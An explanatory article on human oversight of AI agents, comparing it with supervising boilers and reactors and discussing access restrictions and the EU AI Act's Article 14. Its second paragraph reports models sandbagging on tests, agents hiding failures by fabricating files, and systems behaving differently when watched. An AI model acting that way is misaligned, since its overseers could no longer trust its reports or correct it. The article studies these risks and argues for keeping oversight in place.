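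When an AI system produces too much work for reviewers to read in full, they have to take samples or rely on software, so they will miss errors. Reviewers are still needed, because without them the same errors would remain and nobody would be looking for them.

The most troubling difference is that an AI system may change its behaviour when someone is watching, whereas a boiler's low-water limiter works the same way whether or not the attendant is in the room. A model may recognise a test and deliberately do badly on it, which researchers call sandbagging, and Barrett and colleagues found that DeepMind had not ruled this out. Mitchell and colleagues cite experiments in which agents concealed failures, for instance by fabricating files. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that the most advanced models are becoming harder to monitor.

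A supervised trial is a sound basis for ending supervision only if the equipment will behave the same way afterwards. If an AI agent behaves well because someone is watching, even a thousand successes under supervision are little evidence of how it will behave unsupervised.

People are therefore likely to be worse supervisors of agents than of plants, and owners of agents lack most of the equipment and evidence that allowed some plants to run without supervisors. Owners can still reduce the hazard by restricting what an agent can access. An agent without access to a payment system cannot make a payment, whatever it is trying to do and however tired its user is. Restricting access is as close as software comes to inherent safety, but it also limits the work an agent can do.

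### Oversight while a system's aims are uncertain

Some researchers think people should keep overseeing AI systems for as long as nobody can verify what the systems are trying to achieve. A system that shares its developers' aims should behave well, but a system with other aims might also behave well until it has something to gain by not doing so. People cannot tell the two apart from a record of good behaviour alone. Until there is better evidence, they need to be able to check such a system, correct it and shut it down.

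The opposing view is that better alignment, meaning training that gives a system the intended aims, will eventually make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated. They also expect even a well-trained agent to fail sometimes, because its users want conflicting things. Training that relies on the approval of worn-out overseers could also produce systems that are harder to oversee.

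People can correct an AI system without watching every step it takes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into three layers. In real-time oversight, someone checks individual outputs and can stop them before they do harm. In systemic oversight, developers look for patterns over days or weeks and retrain or redesign the system. In compliance oversight, officials enforce laws and contracts. The stopgap argument applies mainly to real-time oversight. A developer who investigates a month of logs has real work to do, as does an attendant who tests a boiler's limiters, but the developer cannot stop a harmful action that takes a minute.

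Whether a poor real-time overseer is worth having depends on what the agent can do. Suppose that of every 100 actions an agent proposes, 90 are worth $10 each and 10 cost $200 each. The overseer stops half the harmful actions and 5 percent of the useful ones. The owner could also restrict the agent's access, which would block a third of the useful actions and reduce the cost of each harmful one to $50.

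| | Gain from useful actions | Loss from harmful actions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full access, no overseer | $900 | $2,000 | −$1,100 |
| Full access, with an overseer | $855 | $1,000 | −$145 |
| Restricted access, no overseer | $600 | $500 | +$100 |
| Restricted access, with an overseer | $570 | $250 | +$320 |

In this invented example, the overseer improves the result, not counting wages, whether or not the agent's access is restricted. Restricting access is enough to make the agent worth using, but adding an overseer without restricting access is not. When a system's aims are uncertain, the owner doesn't know how often it will act harmfully or how much those actions could cost. That uncertainty is a reason to keep the overseer, and a stronger reason to limit the agent's access.

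### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. In Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, and disregard, override or reverse it. They must also stay alert to their own tendency to rely on it too much. The article calls for a stop button, or something similar, that halts the system in a safe state, a requirement that many AI agents would have trouble meeting.

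The Act classifies a system as high-risk mainly by its use. The listed uses include hiring, credit scoring and safety components in the supply of electricity, gas and water. A learned protection system at a power station could therefore fall under Article 14, but a controller that only saves steam or an ordinary programming assistant probably would not. The required oversight depends on the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting, so Article 14 does not require someone to watch every system continuously.

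Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties were to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Developers should check the timetable in force before relying on these dates.

A person who can oversee a system will not necessarily do it well. Mitchell and colleagues complain that rules of this kind are written with little attention to whether people can realistically follow them. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can leave people responsible for harm they cannot prevent.

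Under Part 53, the American rules for advanced reactors, a designer who shows that a plant's safety does not depend on its operators can qualify for lighter staffing requirements. Article 14 has no comparable exemption, so the developer of a high-risk AI system as forgiving as the SLOWPOKE-2 reactor would still have to design it so that a person can oversee it.
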